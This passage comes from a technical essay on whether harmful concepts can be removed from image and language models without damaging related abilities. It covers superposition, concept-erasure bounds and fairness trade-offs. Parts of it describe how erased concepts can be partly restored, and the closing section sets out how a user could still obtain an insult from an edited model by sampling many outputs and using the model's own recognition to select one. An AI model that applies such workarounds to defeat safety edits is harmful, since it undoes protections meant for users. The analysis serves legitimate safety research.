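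Measurements at other layers and denoising steps only partly answer the objection that κ depends on where it is measured. The ranking of the five main targets by κ is fairly stable, with rank correlations of at least 0.80 between the default layer and five others. For a slightly larger set of concepts, the correlations between the default step and two others were 0.93 and 0.96. The values of κ are less stable. Castle's κ is 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40, and in one layer castle overlaps with its neighbours more than cat does. κ is therefore more useful for ranking concepts by risk than for calculating how much damage is unavoidable.

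Wang and colleagues tested only object concepts, and they note that harmful content, among other things, remains untested. They suggest that similar trade-offs could arise in language models, but testing this would require new definitions of a concept and of what it means to preserve one.

### The counting argument from superposition

A more general argument for a model limit is based on *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks. Some features in such a layer must overlap, and the argument is that if every feature overlaps with another, removing one always damages another.

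But the forced overlap shrinks in larger layers, as the earlier examples with 12 and 100,000 features showed. Those figures come from the Welch bound, which states that for n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest absolute cosine between two of them is at least

√[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))]

This follows from the n × n table of all the cosines. Its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are above zero, so their squares add up to at least n²/d. The squared cosines have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. The diagonal contributes n to that sum, because each direction has a cosine of 1 with itself. Subtracting n from n²/d and dividing by the n(n − 1) other entries gives the expression under the root. The average squared cosine between different directions is therefore at least this large, and so is the largest one.

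For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 0.03. If an edit deletes everything along one feature's direction, another feature with a cosine of 0.03 to it loses only 0.09% of its strength (0.03²). *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) estimates that up to about d²/2 directions can have overlaps near √(1/d). For 1,000 dimensions, that is half a million directions with overlaps still around 0.03.

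Small overlaps can add up when many features are active. With 100 other features active, each with strength 1 and a random sign, the typical interference on one feature is √(100 × 0.0009), or 0.3. But each input usually activates only a few features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a nonlinear step can then suppress most of the small, rare interference.

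Two features can sometimes be separated even when they overlap completely. Shi and colleagues describe a one-dimensional layer that stores two features. Suppose one feature makes the activation positive, the other makes it negative, and they are never active together. The cosine between them is −1, but setting every positive value to zero removes the first and leaves the second unchanged. Scaling the activation down, which is a linear edit, would weaken both.

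Computing with features is more demanding than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. A network near this limit might have little room to give two abilities separate machinery. But for a large network the limit is far above n, and it doesn't show which abilities overlap.

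The data probably affect overlap more than the lack of room does. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that when features often occur together, networks can arrange them so that their overlap helps to reconstruct the input. Related features then form clusters, especially when the layer is narrow. The overlap between a harmful behaviour and a closely related useful one could therefore be much larger than 0.03. An engineer has to measure this overlap because it can't be calculated from the counting argument.

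### Erasing information that the control needs

There are firmer limits when the goal is to erase all information about a concept from a model's internal representations. Let C record whether a text is insulting, let X be the original representation, and let Z be the representation after the erasure. Complete erasure means that Z is statistically independent of C. Under that condition, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that

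I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | C)

The left side is the number of bits of information that Z retains about X. The right side is the number of bits needed to specify X for someone who already knows C. The proof assumes that the set of representations is finite and that no representation occurs both with and without the concept.

Suppose X takes 1,024 equally likely values, half of them for insulting texts. Specifying X takes 10 bits, or 9 if we already know C, which is whether the text is insulting. Completely erasing C therefore removes at least 1 bit of information about X and can leave the other 9. An edit that keeps 9.5 bits must leave at least half a bit of information about C.

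The loss is only one bit in ten, but content moderation depends on that bit. If Z is independent of C, so is any label that a model computes from Z. Whatever the method, the model can then spot insults no better than a guess made without reading the text.

Controls that depend on the concept only partly also suffer. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, study yes-or-no predictions that must be independent of a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. If Y is the correct answer and C the attribute, the error rates in the two groups satisfy

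Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |P(Y = 1 | C = 0) − P(Y = 1 | C = 1)|

For example, suppose 90% of insulting comments break a forum's rules and 10% of other comments do. A classifier whose answers don't depend on whether a comment is insulting flags the same share q of both groups. Its error rate is at least |q − 0.9| on the insulting comments and at least |q − 0.1| on the rest. These add up to at least 80%, so at least one group has an error rate of 40% or more. If rule-breaking were equally common in both groups, the bound would be zero.

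The loss of accuracy comes from requiring independence. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that other standards of fairness, such as equal error rates, often reduce accuracy little or not at all.

Weaker forms of erasure leave more room to avoid collateral damage. *Linear* erasure only requires that no linear classifier can read the concept from the activations. *LEACE* (2023) gives an example with two activations, x₁ and x₂ = x₁ + C, where x₁ and the concept C are independent and each is −1 or +1 at random. Setting x₂ to zero erases C with an average squared change of 2, while replacing x₂ with x₁ erases C with an average squared change of only 1. The second edit disturbs later layers less, even though both edits act on the same mixed activation.

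*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) extends this idea to protect a chosen control. Its edit makes a concept linearly unreadable while exactly preserving the covariance between the activations and the control's labels. The edit works if, after the activations are rescaled to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, no direction associated with the concept is also a combination of the directions associated with the control. The two sets of directions can still be close together.

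Holstege and colleagues also prove that if someone retrains an unregularised linear classifier after the edit, its predictions depend only on which directions the edit deleted, not on how the edit rearranged the rest. The method limits damage to a model that stays fixed, but it cannot restore deleted information.

A nonlinear classifier may still recover a concept after linear erasure. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, gradually erase concepts to keep nonlinear classifiers from recovering them, and track how much performance on a useful task falls. Performance fell less for more capable language models, whose representations separated the concepts better.

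Subtracting a behaviour doesn't normally require erasing the concept behind it. A model can stop writing insults and still represent whether a text is insulting. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) formally separates how much of a concept shows in a model's output, which depends on the final decoding stage, from how much remains in its hidden representations, which depends on the rest of the network. An edit that only suppresses the output could preserve a moderator's ability to recognise insults, but it also leaves information that someone could use to restore the behaviour. Erasing that information would make the removal harder to reverse, but it would also destroy the moderator's ability.

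### Limits that another model escapes

One model that lacks the removed concept but keeps its other abilities is enough to show that the task itself doesn't make the damage unavoidable. The robot policy retrained without the drawer skill kept its other skills, so the damage from subtracting that skill came from the method or the starting model. There is no such counterexample for the five concepts neighbouring "dog", because a model that draws puppies or labradors is drawing dogs.

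Training can also change how much two abilities share, as Wybitul and colleagues showed when they separated biology from other subjects. The representations of medicine, chemistry and earth science moved only about two-thirds as far from biology's as those of the remaining subjects did. The team suspects that articles on these three subjects contain unlabeled biology. If so, part of the remaining overlap comes from the subjects themselves, since a good article on infectious disease has to explain some biology.

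Wang and colleagues' results do not settle which kind of limit applies to horses and donkeys, because all thirteen methods start from a model that can already draw horses. Training a similar model without any horse pictures and asking it to draw donkeys would settle the question. If it drew them well, the trade-off would be a limit of the existing model or methods.

Such a counterexample may be of little use to someone who has only a finished model. A developer can separate biology from other subjects during pretraining, or leave some data out, but an engineer who downloads the model cannot. That engineer can face a real limit even though a different model would not have it.

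### Harmful abilities made of benign parts

The argument for a task limit is strongest when the harmful ability consists of useful ones. Writing a fraudulent email from a bank, for example, requires fluent prose, a formal tone and some knowledge of how banks write to customers. An honest assistant needs all three. Clean removal is impossible if

min { s_A(θ′) : s_B(θ′) ≥ b } > a

B stands for the benign parts taken together. The condition means that any model good enough at those parts is also too good at the harmful whole.

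Wang and colleagues generated pictures with image models from prompts about things like jockeys and racetracks, without using the word "horse". Before any edit, 75.5% of the pictures showed a horse. ESD reduced this to 33.5% and STEREO to 7.5%. But a faithful picture of a horse race contains horses, so no model that has lost the ability to draw horses can still draw horse races.

Parts that remain after an edit can also restore the target. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tested erased models on related concepts and compositional variants that should have disappeared along with the target. The edits worked well on the variants closest to the target and less well on those further away. Even the two better methods left models able to generate about a quarter of what they should have lost.

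A model may have learned the steps of a dangerous procedure without being able to plan the whole, and some harmful abilities depend on a few specific facts that benign work rarely needs. In such cases, it would be better to remove those facts, or the ability to plan that procedure, than the general skills.

The ability to recognise harmful text can also make up for a weakened ability to write it. Suppose that after subtraction a model can still recognise insults, but only one in 10,000 of the sentences it writes is insulting. A user could generate about 30,000 sentences, which would have a 95% chance of including at least one insult, and have the model pick out the most insulting. If a stronger edit reduced the rate to one in a million, the user would need about three million sentences. As long as the model can both recognise insults and write varied text, subtraction can increase the number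 of sentences a user must generate to get an insult, but cannot rule one out.
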